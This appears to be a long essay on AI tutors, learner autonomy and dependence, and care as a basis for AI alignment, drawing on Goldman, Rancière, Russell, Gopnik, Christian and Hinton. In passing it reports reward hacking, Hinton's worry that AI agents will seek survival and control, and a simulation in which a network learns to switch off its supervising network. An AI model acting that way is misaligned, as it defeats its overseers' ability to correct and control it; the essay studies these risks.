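A simple, direct test after the tutoring would be to give students twenty AI-written solutions, five of them wrong, and ask which to reject. Researchers would have to count correct solutions rejected as well as errors caught, because a student who rejects all twenty catches every error but has learned only to distrust AI. A student who rejects four of the wrong solutions and none of the right ones has judged much better. The errors should also be ones a current model might make, since a student could learn to spot GPT-4's arithmetic slips and still miss subtler mistakes.

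The outcome that matters most for autonomy is independent judgement on contested questions, such as whether a city should cap rents. None of the trials above measured it directly. The closest evidence is from the essays in Contractor and Reyes's trial, where one topic asked students to decide which of three barriers to carbon capture matters most and defend their choice. A week after using AI, students wrote unaided essays that scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the control group's, though this could have been chance (p = 0.083). Their essays were no more alike than the control group's. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers compared the wording of the essays, and two students can word the same borrowed opinion differently.

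*Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* describes a planned test of skills a little closer to independent judgement. About eighty trainee biology teachers would develop research questions with either a Socratic tutor or an ordinary chatbot, then try to do the same on a new topic. Experts would rate the results. Thinking of a good question takes judgement and has no single right answer, but people don't disagree about it the way they disagree about rents.

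Better exam results wouldn't show whether students had formed their own opinions. An AI tutor could teach economics so well that a whole class got top marks, and still leave nearly all of them with the tutor's opinion of rent control. Their skill would be real, but it might make them more confident in an opinion they had never seriously questioned.

Researchers could test whether AI tutors leave students able to judge for themselves by randomly assigning students to one of two tutors that teach the same facts equally well but lean in opposite directions on rent control. A month later, the students would write about rent control without AI and answer the best objection to their own view. Suppose 70% of those with the first tutor favoured rent control, compared with 40% of those with the second. Apart from chance, at least 30 in every 100 students would have reached a different conclusion with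 the other tutor, however well they argued for their view. If the two groups reached similar conclusions and could answer the objections, that would be some evidence that the students could judge for themselves. The answers are needed because the groups would also reach similar conclusions if the students had ignored their tutor.

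## When the gap in knowledge never closes

A student who can answer the best objection to her own opinion can also look for objections to her teacher's. Most learners grow up and eventually do this as equals. Suppose a father teaches his daughter that all debt is shameful. At thirty she understands mortgages as well as he does, so she can reconsider what he taught her, tell him he is wrong and take out a loan without asking him. As Biesta recounts, Immanuel Kant defined enlightenment in 1784 as release from an immaturity in which people can't use their own understanding without someone else's direction.

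The expectation that a child will one day know as much as her parents also improves her upbringing before that day comes. A father who expects his daughter to judge him as an equal has a reason not to teach her things she will later see through. Parents often rely on a child's future agreement, which is worth more if she understands the subject as well as they do.

People may never be able to judge AI systems as equals. A system that knows more economics than a woman does at twenty could be even further ahead of her when she is sixty, however well it has taught her. She could still disagree with it, but she would usually have to expect it to be right. She could also leave, but if she switched to a similar system, she would still be learning from one that knew far more than she did. If an educator's influence is acceptable partly because the learner will one day judge it as an equal, then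 a superhuman AI system's influence lacks that justification.

### Choosing between experts

One reply is that independence doesn't require equal knowledge. Adults rely on doctors all their lives without studying medicine, and we don't regard them as children for it. But they wouldn't be very independent if they had to trust doctors blindly. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone who will remain a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He thinks she can have reasons to believe that an expert has good grounds for a conclusion, even if she doesn't have those grounds herself. Her evidence might come from the experts' arguments, agreement among other experts, credentials, signs of bias, or track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of these sources work much less well for AI systems.

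A novice usually can't assess experts' arguments directly, because they depend on claims that only experts can check. But she can watch the experts debate, and if one rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are unreliable signs of knowledge, since a skilled debater may have both without knowing more. Current AI systems can produce a fluent answer to almost any point, whether or not the answer is true. A debate between two equally capable systems might be more useful, because each could find the other's mistakes, but only if the truth is easier to defend to a novice than a falsehood.

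Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but hearing from them adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only some of the time, if that person is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

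Suppose a woman starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question and consults AI systems that each get such questions right 80% of the time. The table shows how confident she should be if they all say yes.

| Who says yes | Her odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two systems that judge independently | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two systems, the second of which copies the first half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
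| A hundred copies of one system that always give the same answer | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Developers train many AI systems on much the same text, and sometimes train one system on another's answers, so agreement between them may be little more evidence than one system's answer. But an expert who starts from someone else's conclusion can still add evidence by looking for flaws in the reasoning, as long as he would have rejected the conclusion if he had found one. So a second AI system that checks the first one's proof is more useful than one that only gives the same answer.

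Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners give them to people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. Benchmarks serve a similar purpose for AI systems. But human examiners can certify only that a system knows what they know, and their approval is much weaker evidence about the questions on which it disagrees with them.

Bias is often easier for a novice to spot. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. A user can similarly ask how an AI company makes its money. She will find it much harder to tell whether training has given the system an unintended bias, or whether all the leading systems share it. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should do if every available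 expert may be biased or have interests that conflict with theirs, and suspects that this is often our situation already.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may become obvious to everyone later. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that hers works again after a repair. Track records work at least as well for AI systems, which answer far more questions than any person. If a system got 300 randomly chosen questions right in a row, we could be about 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 1%.

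However, that confidence wouldn't extend to other kinds of questions. An AI's good record on eclipses is little evidence that it can judge whether someone should have children. Developers also replace their models often, and a new model may not be as reliable as the last.

Sometimes none of these sources settles the matter. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should give up on the problem as Goldman framed it. A novice who can't tell which expert is right could suspend judgement, but a patient may have to choose a treatment anyway.

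Patients don't have to rely on their own judgement alone for protection, because other doctors know as much as theirs does and can read the notes, give a second opinion or testify in court. If AI systems surpassed every human in medicine, no human expert would know enough to check them in the same way. The comparison with doctors therefore shows that one person can remain a novice for life and still be independent, but it doesn't show that everyone could do so at once.

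### Catching up one topic at a time

People could still catch up with AI in particular subjects. Spanish verb endings are a limited topic, so a woman who has learned them can check an AI tutor's corrections, even if the tutor is much better at physics. She can do this even if she is slower than the tutor, just as someone who can do long multiplication can catch a faulty calculator. People may even know more than AI about some topics. A woman with diabetes who has measured her blood sugar for years may know better than any system which breakfasts raise it, at least until she gives the system her measurements.

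This works less well for important decisions, which usually involve several topics. Whether to have back surgery depends on anatomy, statistics, the surgeon's record and how much the patient minds the pain. If she can follow everything but the statistics, an adviser can use them to steer her. She could ask a friend who understands statistics, and people can divide up many subjects this way. But no group of friends will match a superhuman system on the newest and hardest questions, where mistakes may be most difficult to notice.

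She can also test the system on topics she knows. If it misleads her about diabetes, she has good reason to doubt it on pensions. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that she can trust it elsewhere, because a system that has talked with her for years could tell which topics she knows well.

### The teacher who knew no Flemish

A more radical reply is that learners become dependent because everyone assumes the teacher is more intelligent. In *The Ignorant Schoolmaster*, the French philosopher Jacques Rancière tells the story of Joseph Jacotot, an exiled French teacher who in 1818 had to teach Flemish students who knew no French, though he knew no Flemish himself. Through an interpreter, he told them to learn the French text of the novel *Télémaque* with the help of a translation printed beside it. When he later asked them to write about the book in French, they did much better than he had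 expected.

According to Citton (2010), the students learned French much as we learn our first language, partly by correcting themselves, and the teacher's main job was to drive their will. Rancière concludes that explanation makes people dependent, because a pupil who always gets an explanation comes to believe that she couldn't have understood without one. In a passage quoted by the education magazine Lib Ed, he writes that it is "the explicator who needs the ignorant and not the other way round". Philipsen's *Die profane Lesestunde des »unwissenden Lehrmeisters«* (2011) describes the same complaint, that ordinary teaching keeps reaffirming the gap it promises to close.

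Jacotot's success doesn't prove that everyone is equally intelligent. *Kritik terhadap Filsafat Pendidikan Jacques Rancière* objects that Rancière confuses unequal intelligence with unequal knowledge. Jacotot's students didn't know French, but they were adults who could already read and reason. The translation also gave them much of what a teacher would have explained. An AI system might reason better than the people it teaches, in which case it couldn't honestly call the difference a myth.

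But Rancière may still be right that a teacher's superiority can discourage learners from looking for themselves. The preschoolers who explored a toy less after a full lesson from a knowledgeable adult are some evidence of this. An essay published by Chto Delat, a Russian collective of artists and writers, argues that teacher and student can avoid domination by sharing a book that belongs to neither of them, with the teacher only making sure that the student keeps searching. An AI tutor could do this too. For example, it could open a court judgment and ask the student which sentence decided the case, instead of summarising it for her. It shouldn't pretend not to know the answer, but it could say that it would like her to look first.

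Jacotot's method may be even more useful in the other direction, when people use it to question an AI system. A teacher who doesn't know the answer can still ask students to show where in the book they found theirs. In the same way, someone who understands less than an AI system can ask it to point to the clause in a contract that supports its advice. She can then read the clause and see whether it means what the system claims. This protects her against invented evidence, but less against selective evidence, because she could still miss a clause the system never mentioned.

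### When is lifelong dependence healthy?

None of these replies shows that people will stop depending on AI systems, but dependence isn't always bad. In the document that sets out Anthropic's aims for Claude, Askell and colleagues compare depending on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, whose information we often can't verify. They think this dependence can be healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust in it responds to how reliable it is. They also accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

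Reliability isn't enough without the second condition. If a man believes everything in his encyclopedia and would have believed a bad one just as readily, he is only lucky that his is good.

Researchers could test whether trust responds to reliability by giving volunteers an assistant that is right about history 95% of the time and about bus routes 60% of the time. If, after a month, volunteers accept 90% of its answers on both subjects, their trust is not responding to its reliability. If they accept 90% of its answers on history and 50% on bus routes, their trust is responding at least roughly. The researchers could also warn everyone at the start that the assistant's quality might change, later make it worse at history, and count how many wrong answers people accept before they notice.

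The persuasion experiments give mixed evidence about how such a test would turn out, since people trusted an assistant more if it had been helpful earlier but were bad at noticing false claims. However, not everyone has to notice. Most readers never check an encyclopedia's claims, but if it became unreliable, somebody would find out and tell the others. A test could therefore also measure whether people ask a system fewer medical questions after independent testers report that its medical answers have become worse. This sensitivity depends on having institutions that do the testing and that people listen to.

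Users of a system that is almost never wrong get little practice at catching mistakes, and nobody can tell whether they would catch one. Luggage screeners at airports hardly ever see a weapon, so some airports insert fake images of weapons into the scans to keep them alert. People who wanted to stay alert could similarly agree to have their assistant occasionally make a deliberate mistake, as long as it corrected the mistake straight afterwards.

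### Skills that nobody needs any more

Even well-placed trust could have bad results if everyone relied on machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because civilisation could continue only if each new generation learned how to run it. Once machines can run it, people will lose this practical reason to learn, and Russell thinks the process would be very hard to reverse. This "human enfeeblement" resembles what happens in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), where people depend on a machine for everything, understand it less and less, and can't stop its decline.

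Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person are bad for everyone together. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to learn to run a town's water supply by hand, and that one person with this skill would save each of 20,000 residents an hour when the automatic system failed. The town would gain 19,000 hours overall, but no resident would spend 1,000 hours to save herself one. All of them might trust the automatic system for good reasons and, on reflection, endorse relying on it. Every resident's reliance could therefore meet the standard for healthy dependence that Askell and colleagues propose, while the town still lost the skill.

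The town could solve this problem by paying an engineer to learn. But Russell also wants people in general to remain capable, and thinks this will take a cultural movement that values autonomy and ability over self-indulgence. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, like a parent who decides it is time for a child to tie her own shoelaces. Refusing suits a child better than an adult who has asked for help. Russell expects people to disagree with machines that refuse, which is partly why he doesn't think a technical solution will be enough.

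Russell doubts that machines will treat us like children forever, partly because we can switch machines off, which children can't do to their parents. But if people lose the skills they would need without AI, they may be unable to switch it off even if they keep the right to. A grown daughter can leave home because she can cook, earn money and find somewhere to live.

### Losing practice at caring

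In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, B. Scot Rousse (2026) argues that the deeper danger is losing the capacity to care about things. By care he means skills that people have to keep practising: being moved by what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and working with others through requests and promises. Care in this sense isn't always good, and Rousse points out that drug cartels care about their business too.

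Suppose a man is wondering whether to give up a secure job and open a bakery. An AI system could estimate his income and the chance that the bakery would fail. But Rousse observes that people are also uncertain about how their commitments will change them. After ten years as a baker, the man might care less about money and more about his regular customers, and judge his decision by standards he doesn't have now. Even a system with an excellent track record couldn't look up the right answer, because his standards depend partly on what he chooses. So he can make this decision himself without knowing as much as the system, but he needs some practice at committing to things when he can't be sure how they will turn out.

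Rousse thinks a system that always recommends the best option could take this practice away. He would prefer one that helped the man work out what matters to him and imagine the trade-offs, without trying to remove all the uncertainty. It should also help the man reconsider later, since caring about something sometimes means giving up an earlier plan.

Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure whether AI has weakened anyone's capacity to care. He also seems to overstate the danger of letting AI draft our messages and arguments, which he thinks cuts the link between a vague concern and a real commitment. People have long signed greeting cards that someone else wrote, and often meant them. Someone who spends less time on paperwork may also have more time for the people she loves.

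Researchers could test part of the argument with students who are choosing a degree. Half would get a recommendation from an AI system, and the other half would get questions about what they wanted and information about each degree. A year later, the researchers could ask both groups why they chose their degree and what they did when it became difficult. They shouldn't count every student who changed degrees as a failure, because some would have good reasons.

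If Rousse is right, accepting whatever reliance people would endorse on reflection is also risky. Someone who has rarely had to decide what matters to her might sincerely endorse an assistant that decides for her, because she has little idea what she is missing. Her endorsement would mean more if she gave it after making such decisions herself for a few months.

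## Care for the learner and whose interests the educator serves

Most parents and many teachers hope the learner will one day manage without them. A company that sells an AI assistant may instead benefit when the assistant makes people's decisions for them. An educator who didn't care about the learner could still ask good questions and give honest reasons, but would have no motive to continue once the learner's dependence became useful. Care provides that motive, so the argument from education is weaker if neither AI systems nor the companies behind them care about the people they influence.

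### Serving someone else's goals

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik contrasts care with contracts in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023). People who make a contract exchange benefits. Carers take on the other person's interests as well as their own, and don't expect a return. Caring relationships are unequal almost by definition, because the carer has abilities or resources that the other person lacks. So the kind of asymmetry that makes people suspicious of AI is normal wherever one person looks after another.

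Care also attaches to particular people. During the pandemic, nursing home workers often explained that they couldn't abandon a resident they knew. A home nurse Gopnik knew bought food for her patients and set rat traps in their rooms, although no insurer paid her to.

Autonomy depends most on carers serving the other person's goals, even when those conflict with the carers' own. A teacher or therapist helps people form desires of their own, whereas a farmer can sell them what they already want. Gopnik thinks being a parent means turning a creature who can't make decisions into one who can. In an earlier column, *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she says children may change or even reject the values they receive, because each generation faces new circumstances. A mother who hoped her son would become a doctor hasn't failed if he becomes a carpenter for reasons of his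 own.

### From rewards to something like care

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), the writer Brian Christian argues that methods for getting AI systems to do what people want have come to look more like care. In the oldest of these methods, a programmer specifies a reward and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The system often finds a way to collect the reward without doing what the programmer intended. Two students in the 1990s rewarded a soccer-playing program for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to vibrate beside the ball and take possession many times a second. Parents run into the same problem. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and soon found her force-feeding him water.

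Around the turn of the millennium, researchers began to build systems that infer a person's goal from her behavior. A model helicopter learned stunts this way from expert pilots. Christian compares the system to an apprentice, and the method resembles care in that the system adopts someone else's goal. But a frail old man may be unable to demonstrate what he needs, and a system that adopted a compulsive gambler's apparent goals would help him gamble.

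In 2017, researchers found that people could teach a system by saying what they preferred. Hardly anyone can demonstrate a backflip, but a person could teach a simulated robot to do one in about an hour by repeatedly choosing the better of two video clips. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way on the preferences of many people. Christian likens the result to the answer a focus group would approve of most.

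He doesn't think this amounts to care, which he believes must also enable people to look after one another and eventually stop needing care. Someone who compares two answers to a tax question can say which is clearer, but her choice doesn't show whether the person who asked will be able to fill in next year's form. Developers who wanted that result would have to measure it separately.

### When carers refuse

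Carers also sometimes act against what a person wants at the moment. Christian lists four possible grounds for this. The table adds examples of how acting on each ground could either help a person grow or keep her under control.

| Ground for refusing | Helping someone grow | Keeping someone under control |
|---|---|---|
| The carer has goals of her own | A mother stops her toddler from pushing a fork into a socket | A father forbids his adult daughter to move away because he would be lonely |
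| The person's future self will be glad | Parents limit a child's sweets | A sect cuts a member off from her friends and promises that she will be grateful |
| The person has higher goals that conflict with this wish | A friend reminds a student of the exam she wants to pass | An adviser decides for a client which of her goals are the higher ones |
| Some things are good for people whatever they want | A doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold | Officials decide which way of life is best and close off the others |

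All four grounds let the carer overrule someone by appealing to something the carer gets to judge. A controlling father can sincerely believe that he is protecting his daughter, so his sincerity isn't a good test. A better test is what happens over several years. Good parents refuse less often as their daughter grows, and she takes over the decisions they used to make. If a parent keeps finding new reasons to decide for her, the refusals probably serve something other than her growth.

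With adults, it also matters whether the carer declines to help or stops the person from acting. A friend who won't lend a gambler money has left him free to gamble. But the difference matters less when the person has nobody else to ask. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL only declines to open a door for an astronaut, but he is outside the ship and HAL controls it. An AI system that ran someone's bank account, front door and medical appointments could likewise control her by declining to help.

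### Hinton's AI mother

Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that developers give AI "maternal instincts" is the best-known attempt to make care the basis of our relations with AI. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton made the proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He argued for it because he expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control, and he doesn't think people can keep dominating systems more intelligent than themselves. He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

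That November, an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had started work on this. He replied "Not really" (Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*) and added that we have to make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself". He has returned to the idea several times in 2026. In late May he spoke at a summit in New York, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) reports that his call for maternal instincts set off a dispute among cognitive scientists. In October he presented the idea at a science festival in Tenerife and, three days later, at a lecture in Vienna.

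Hinton thinks that most caring AI systems wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Similarly, a loving mother would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her baby, for the baby's sake. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the care is already there and that the system can foresee which changes would weaken it. A mother who became a little more distracted each month might never face such a choice. Hinton seems to share some of this doubt. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned in Tenerife whether the protective drive could last in systems able to rewrite their own code.

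The comparison is also weak on where the care comes from, because babies did nothing to make their mothers care. Gopnik points out that a mammal mother and her young are in serious conflict, since every calorie that goes into milk is lost to her. She puts the baby first because of genes, hormones and brain mechanisms that evolved. AI developers would have to create something equivalent on purpose, in systems without that history. If they failed, the people who depended on those systems might be no more able than a baby to correct the mistake.

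Fathers, grandparents and unrelated adults go through similar bodily changes when they look after babies, and Gopnik concludes that we love people because we care for them. This gives some reason to hope that an AI system would also come to care about people by helping them, though nobody has shown that AI systems have anything comparable to the brains and hormones that evolved to produce this response in those adults.

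A baby also controls much less than Hinton's wording suggests. Its crying can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and which vaccinations it has. It affects *whether* she looks after it much more than *how*. That kind of influence could be enough for Hinton's main purpose, keeping humanity alive, but it wouldn't make people autonomous. Hinton doesn't claim that a kind superintelligence would leave us in charge. In an interview quoted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he warned that an AI much smarter than us would often take control away "because that's the way to get stuff done".

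Human mothers normally look after a baby so that it can become an adult. If AI systems stay far ahead of people, they might never regard anyone as grown up. A defender could answer that mothers don't stop caring when their children grow up. A woman of seventy may rush to the hospital if her son is ill, but she doesn't choose his job. An AI system modelled on her would protect people and leave their decisions to them, which is a much more attractive version of the proposal. But besides an instinct to keep people alive, the system would need to respect their choices when it disagreed with them, which some loving mothers never manage to do with their adult children.

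In her column, Gopnik reverses the roles. She thinks that if truly autonomous AI ever appears, people will have to care for *it* and help it form its own goals. She asks whether we really want "robot Stepford Wives" who suppress their own goals. She was writing in the days of GPT-3, well before Hinton's proposal, but her question is awkward for him because he believes that current AI models are "already conscious" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). If he is right, he is asking developers to create conscious beings who will always put us first. We don't ask this of human mothers, who can have careers and friends and whose babies need them less every year.

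### Teaching a network to care

Balogh's paper, from November 2026, is an early technical attempt at the proposal. Balogh argues that before a machine can be a mother, it has to be a child that learns to care. The child is a neural network in a small simulated world where people get thirsty. It can bring them water or carry on with its own task, which earns it a reward. It has two steps to answer each request. If the water is poisoned, the child has to replace it first. During training, a "mother" network evaluates the child's proposed actions and blocks harmful ones. Balogh then removes the mother and checks whether the child still helps.

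Balogh uses a veto to stop the child from neglecting people. The child first rules out every action that is unacceptable by its learned measure of harm, and only then chooses the action it likes best. If every action would do some harm, it must choose among the least harmful. The veto is needed because a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed penalty for neglect. Suppose the child gains 3 for bringing water and loses 1,000 for ignoring a request. It will still ignore the request if its own task is worth more than 1,003.

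The measure also has to include future harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, a child that considered only immediate harm would carry on with its own task, since that hurts nobody yet. It would then have too little time to replace the water and deliver it.

With these protections, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes after the mother had gone. A measure trained with two people in the world also permitted nothing unsafe when Balogh checked it with 128 people. This shows that learned care can persist after the supervisor leaves, at least in a world where Balogh supplied the definition of harm and a correct model of what each action does. He also protected the veto and the rules for updating the measure. He has no general result about whether the child would choose to keep these protections, which is close to the doubt Hinton raised. When Balogh let the child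 switch the mother off during training, doing so became its best option once the reward for helping fell below about 82% of the reward for its own task.

Balogh's definition of harm also leaves out people's independence. Under it, the child does wrong if someone goes thirsty or drinks poison, but not if it serves everyone perfectly forever and nobody learns to fetch their own water. As with the formal models of when a carer should step back, a system will aim for people's independence only if its objective includes it or makes it useful.

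### The company behind the tutor

Even a system that cared about its users would normally belong to a company with other concerns. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* calls this a layered relationship and compares it to hiring a nanny. The parents pay the nanny under a contract, and she looks after the child, with some authority over him within limits the parents set. A paid nanny may still come to care about the child and worry about what happens to him after she leaves.

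The comparison with a nanny fails because the parents who employ her also care about the child. If they can't afford her any more, they will try to prepare him for her departure. An AI company has no such concern for a user unless that concern also serves its own interests, and it might withdraw a system because it could make more money using the computers for something else. It can also change how the system behaves. After an update to the companion app Replika, its characters stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users reported that this had harmed them. The company may have had good reasons, but a user who feels close to such a character depends on the company's decisions, which the character doesn't control.

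An adult user is the customer and can cancel, which is a protection the child lacks. But she has nobody like the child's parents, who know the nanny and can judge the nanny's work from outside. People who run a freely available model on their own computers avoid some of these problems, since its developer can't change or withdraw their copy, but they still depend on choices the developer made when training it.

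### Who gains when the learner leaves?

Parents, teachers and companies have different interests in a learner's independence. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Educator | What they lose when she no longer needs them | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Some company and influence | Time, money and pride, and perhaps help in old age |
| Salaried teacher | Almost nothing, because another class arrives next year | Pride and a good reputation |
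| Private tutor paid by the hour | Her fees | Recommendations |
| AI company that sells subscriptions | Her subscription, if she cancels | Recommendations, and lower computing costs if she keeps paying but asks less |
| AI company that sells advertising | The time she would have spent near the adverts | Recommendations |

Parents don't always want their children to become independent. Some dread an empty house, and others need a child's labour on the farm. The salaried teacher may be in the best position of the five, even though she gains little from a pupil's independence. Her pay is the same whether or not the pupil still needs her, so she needs to care only a little to do the right thing. A company that profits from dependence needs a much stronger reason to give it up.

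Suppose a language app costs £15 a month. A woman who learns enough Spanish in six months pays £90 and leaves. If the app taught her more slowly and kept her for two years, the company would earn £360. To earn as much by teaching her well, it would need her to persuade three other people to join and pay £90 each. The numbers are invented and ignore the company's costs, but recommendations would have to be very effective to close a gap of this size.

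The maker of a general AI assistant has little reason to keep a user from learning any one skill, because someone who has learned Spanish may still use the assistant for her taxes. The company might even benefit if she became ambitious enough to attempt harder things. But the company gains most from her habit of turning to the assistant first, so she could learn a great deal from it and still become less inclined to start thinking about a problem by herself.

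*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that providers have incentives to design for frequent and prolonged use. A company could arrive at such a design without anyone intending it, by testing thousands of small changes and keeping those that brought people back, whatever their reasons for returning. A private tutor also earns more when a pupil learns slowly, but he knows her and would have to face her if he wasted her time.

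Schools or employers could instead pay the company for each learner who passes a test without AI. This would be better than paying for hours of use, but the company could still game the payment, as Gans's daughter gamed her reward. It might teach only what was on the test, or turn away anyone who seemed likely to fail. Audits and competition could help, although no payment scheme is likely to replace an educator who wants the learner to do well.

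### Does the educator have to feel anything?

Some people think an educator must have real feelings of care for the learner. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* argues that students make an effort partly because a teacher respects them and expects a lot of them, and that this works only if someone really has those attitudes. Students don't work hard to make an "Assessment and Feedback Service" proud of them. The page also cites a similar warning from Joseph Weizenbaum, who made an early therapy chatbot and pointed out in 1977 that patients knew its messages didn't express a real person's acceptance.

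Feeling can also make people more reliable. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* defines care as concern for someone's well-being for its own sake, and observes that an AI system may stop being helpful when its programming changes or the payments end. No contract covered what the nurse did with the rat traps, and a person who merely followed instructions would probably have left the rats alone.

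The opposite view is that an educator who reliably behaves well doesn't also need to care about the learner. A teacher can privately dislike a pupil and still give her what she is entitled to by teaching her patiently and fairly. A father who adores his daughter but can't bear to let her decide anything doesn't give her what she is entitled to. An AI tutor doesn't get tired or burn out from too much empathy, so it might behave well more consistently than either. Even the Western University page says that a student who is embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgemental teacher may be better off asking an AI.

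The second view seems right about whether influence is legitimate. A learner's autonomy depends on what her educator does, as long as he would also do it when nobody was watching and when it was to his disadvantage. The first view may be right about motivation, since some students will work only for a person. But AI consciousness might not solve the problem, because a conscious being can be indifferent or cruel.

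Signs of affection are much weaker evidence of later behavior when they come from an AI system than when they come from a person, because the system can produce affectionate words whether or not it would act on them. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* describes the resulting dilemma for AI companions. Constant reminders that the companion doesn't really care may upset users, but without reminders they may trust it too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. An AI tutor can avoid most of this dilemma by being useful and friendly without claiming to love its students.

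Testers could check directly whether an AI tutor reliably serves its learners by having learners tell it that they know enough and want to stop, when some really do know enough and others are about to fail an exam. A tutor that served the learners would congratulate the first group and help them leave, and would tell the second group what they still couldn't do. One that served the company's interest in keeping them would find reasons for both groups to stay. The testers would have to repeat this after every major update, because the company could change the tutor's behaviour overnight.

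## Outside checks on educators and on AI systems

A company that can change its AI tutor's behaviour overnight needs someone outside the company to watch it. Several people normally watch a child's educators. If a father tells his daughter that all doctors are crooks, her mother may disagree, and her grandmother may mention the surgeon who saved her own sight. If a teacher bullies a pupil in class, the other pupils see it, and a colleague who teaches the same pupil an hour later may notice too. Inspectors visit schools, and courts can remove children from dangerous homes. We trust parents and teachers partly because other people would probably notice if they abused their position. These checks can protect a child who is too young to notice that anything is wrong.

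### The law on politics in English schools

Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that pupils "are offered a balanced presentation of ..." when a political issue comes up at school. Both duties fall on the people who supervise teachers, so the safeguards don't depend on each teacher noticing her own bias.

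The leading case is the High Court's *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (2007). The government had sent state secondary schools a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, asked the court to declare this unlawful. The judge held that "partisan" means one-sided, whether or not a political party holds the view. He also held that a teacher can show a partisan film without promoting it, as long as the class discusses it properly, because otherwise no history class could watch Nazi propaganda.

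Dimmock's lawyer argued that "balanced" meant equal time for the other side, but the judge said it meant only "fair and dispassionate". A teacher may therefore strongly prefer the theory that the moon is not made of green cheese and mention the alternative briefly.

The judge accepted that the film was broadly accurate, but he examined nine apparent errors. For example, pupils might think that the sea could soon rise by seven metres, when scientists expected a rise of that size to take millennia. Gore also said that everyone from some Pacific nations had been forced to evacuate to New Zealand, but there was no evidence of this. The government rewrote its notes for teachers to address all nine and agreed to send every school a printed copy. The judge then let the schools keep the film, but said that without these changes the government would have broken both sections.

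A father started this check but could not have completed it alone. His lawyers drew up a long list of alleged errors, and the judge compared them with the latest report of the UN's climate panel and the evidence of the government's own expert. The judge thought it "impossible" that teachers could have found the flaws without guidance. Supervision inside schools would probably have failed too, because the government had supplied the film and had said in a leaflet that influencing children's opinions was crucial.

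Most cases never reach a court. The government's guidance, *Political impartiality in schools*, gives the example of a teacher who tells a class that one country's political system is objectively the best in the world. After a complaint, the school might ask her to explain in the next lesson that this was her own opinion. The guidance also recommends that a teacher stay in the room when an outside speaker visits, so that someone who knows the pupils can follow up on what the speaker said.

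These checks depend on people noticing problems and acting on them. O'Brien, in *Getting politics out of the classroom*, complains that schools face no consequences when they clearly break the neutrality rules. A proposal described by the Society of Conservative Lawyers would have school inspectors report on compliance and would allow parents to sue. Both sources are partisan, but parents do need to know about a lesson before they can object to it.

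The people who do the checking can also be biased. In *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools*, Torres (2026) analysed a survey of 537 American adults, 57% of whom said schools should not promote particular political views. Each then read about a teacher who told his class how he had voted. Democrats and Republicans were about one and a half times as likely to object if he had voted for the other party's candidate as if he had voted for their own. A town where nearly everyone votes the same way may therefore overlook teaching that a more divided town would stop.

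### When teachers say what they think

*Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2017) draws on a study of American high schools that McAvoy carried out with Diana Hess. Of 518 students surveyed, 79% thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions in class. But the students who approved of sharing firmly opposed pushing or preaching. Sharing a view means presenting it as one of many, while advocating it means trying to get students to adopt it. Teachers in the study did often advocate registering to vote.

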